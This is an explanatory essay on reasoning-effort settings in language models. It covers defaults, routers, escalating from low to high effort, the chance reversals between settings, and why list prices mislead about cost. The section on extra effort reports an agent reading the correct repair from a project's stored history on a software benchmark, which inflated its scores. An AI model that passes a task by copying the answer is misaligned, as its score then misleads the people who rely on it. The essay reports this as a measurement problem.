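Models use a default effort setting when the user doesn't choose one. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) compared the models' documentation with their behaviour in July 2026. The GPT-5.6 models ran at medium effort by default. Anthropic's documentation listed high effort as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both also use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to think about each request, if at all. Developers can switch thinking off in Sonnet 5, but Fable 5 returned an error when Moon tried to do so.

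Moon also ran Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems, five times with high effort requested and five times with the setting left out. According to the documentation, the two are equivalent, but calls cost 8.0 cents each with high effort requested and 7.0 cents with the default, a difference that chance would not readily explain. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% with the default, too close to tell apart. The explicit requests always came first in the queue, which may have affected the results.

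Even at a fixed effort setting, models use more tokens on harder questions. *GIM* (2026) reports that token use rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty in essentially every model and at every level of thinking. The effort setting seems to multiply that token use.

A router instead chooses which model to use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A router has to choose before any model starts on the answer. A cascade tries a cheaper model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the answer looks inadequate, so it has more information when it decides but sometimes runs both models.

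### Whether higher effort fails tasks that lower effort solves

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues compared effort settings on eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They used AIME problems, GPQA science questions, and two sets of agent tasks: the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, every model failed at its highest setting on at least one task that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks that it had previously solved and solved five that it had previously failed.

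These reversals do not show that extra effort made any task harder, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If a task has a 50% pass rate at both settings, the model will solve it at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one a quarter of the time. Thirty such tasks would produce seven or eight losses on average, and about as many gains. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 tasks changed result. If gains and losses were equally likely, 13 changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

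Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs per setting for each of five models. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when it moved from high to extra-high effort. Chance can produce this pattern. A task with an unchanged pass rate of 20% has a 24% probability of at least one success in the first four runs and none in the next four. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occurred "at rates comparable to chance" and do not call them systematic declines. The finding is a reason to be cautious about results from a single run, but it is not evidence that thinking harder is harmful.

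Most average scores rise with effort. Between low and extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 76% to 97% on AIME and from 49% to 71% on Terminal-Bench. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, found that the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort. A few other models' scores fell by less than two points, within the margin of error. Some runs failed because longer reasoning filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account.

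A clearer decline appears in *CaveBench* (2026), which asks models to infer hidden physical mechanisms from images. On 200 questions, moving from low to high effort raised the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0% (from 31 correct answers to 16). A drop that large would rarely happen by chance. *CaveBench* suggests that models that reason for longer use more details of the image, including ones they have misread. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) also found large differences between models on experimental science. Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort but used many tokens to do so, while Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still did badly.

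### What the extra effort does

More effort can change an agent's method as well as the length of its reasoning. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the correct repair was sometimes still in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high, while its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59% at both settings. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from finding the existing repair, though 44 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from effort.

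Agents also checked their work more at high effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, though the extra checks could not have changed the result. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times as much on the original SWE-Bench Pro. The largest ratio for any model was 42.

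Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call has to process the growing record of earlier work, so the tasks cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort.

A better task description can reduce the effort an agent needs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original report of one software bug fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Across ten better-structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded 99.6% of the time.

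### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues tested whether models could choose their own effort setting after reading the task, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simple rule did better. Each model ran at the lowest effort, had its result checked, and ran again at the highest effort only if it had failed. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving across models was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA, with at least as many successes. On Terminal-Bench, the rule cost more for four of the eight models.

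The ladder keeps every success at low effort and retries only the failures at high effort, so its success rate in this comparison could not have been lower than the fixed setting's. It also gets one more attempt than the fixed setting. Sun and colleagues therefore used DeepSWE to compare ways of using two attempts, with the second made only if the first failed. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task for three of the models.

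| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, switching the second of two low-effort attempts to extra-high effort costs about $12 per additional task solved. Switching the first attempt as well costs about $73 per additional task solved. A user who values a solved task at $50 is therefore better off starting at low effort and retrying at extra-high, while one who values it at $200 is better off starting at extra-high. For Luna, switching the first attempt as well costs less than a dollar per additional task solved, because its first attempt at low effort almost always fails. These comparisons assume a reliable check on the result. Without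 one, a user who starts at low effort will keep wrong answers from that attempt.

### Why price lists mislead

To control their spending, users also need to know what a setting will cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight models on 12 tasks and found that in 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash cost 80% less per token than GPT-5.4 but 38% more over all the tasks. In an earlier version of the study, with nine tasks and no agents, the share was 22%.

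A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run, mainly because it uses more thinking tokens. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 and Gemini 3 Flash more than 11,000. Both answered correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash cost 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token. In the earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without thinking tokens, and 70% of these price reversals disappeared. The most extreme reversal, a 28-fold difference, is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with a Claude model whose extended thinking was off. Each model ran at a single setting, and those settings were not equivalent, so the study ranks particular configurations.

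The same model can also use very different numbers of thinking tokens each time it attempts the same problem. Chen and colleagues gave each of 60 AIME problems to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest. The largest difference was 9.7-fold, for GPT-5 Mini on one problem, while the largest for Gemini 3 Flash was twofold. A forecast based only on the question cannot predict this variation. Question length was almost useless for predicting cost, while using the cost of similar past questions reduced the average error by 23%.

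### Who should set the amount of thinking

The right amount of thinking depends heavily on what a mistake would cost, which users know. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) estimated that on hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were worth their extra cost once an error cost more than 20 cents. If waiting cost $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10, and at $10 a minute it was $100. These figures are out of date, but waiting still matters. Sun and colleagues valued users' time at the average American wage and found that waiting made up 58% to 98% of the full cost of their agent runs, assuming the user did nothing else meanwhile.

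Users who pay for high effort and get a correct answer cannot tell whether low effort would have been enough. Economists call such a purchase a credence good. Car repairs are a familiar example.

Developers can measure this by running the same tasks at many settings, so they are well placed to choose defaults, but their interests may differ from the user's. A company that charges by the token earns more from longer reasoning, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money by shortening it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines the first case for systems that sample answers until they agree. A provider can keep sampling after the answers agree and charge for the extra ones, which adds up quickly when each contains long reasoning.

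Unlike the other two, the model gets evidence of how hard a problem is while working on it. In Sun and colleagues' test, models failed to choose their own effort level well. This counts against choosing a level from the task description, but those models had not yet tried the task. Adjusting effort during the work is more promising, though a model that cannot detect its own mistakes will also misjudge when to stop.

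It is probably best for the user to state what a right answer is worth and the most they will pay, and for the model to decide when to stop within that limit, with an outside check wherever one exists. Developers would have to train the model for this and report what the thinking cost. Today's settings do not quite allow it, since "high" specifies neither a value nor a limit. Inkling's training comes close because it penalizes each token, but Sun and colleagues still had to choose among named levels when they used Inkling.
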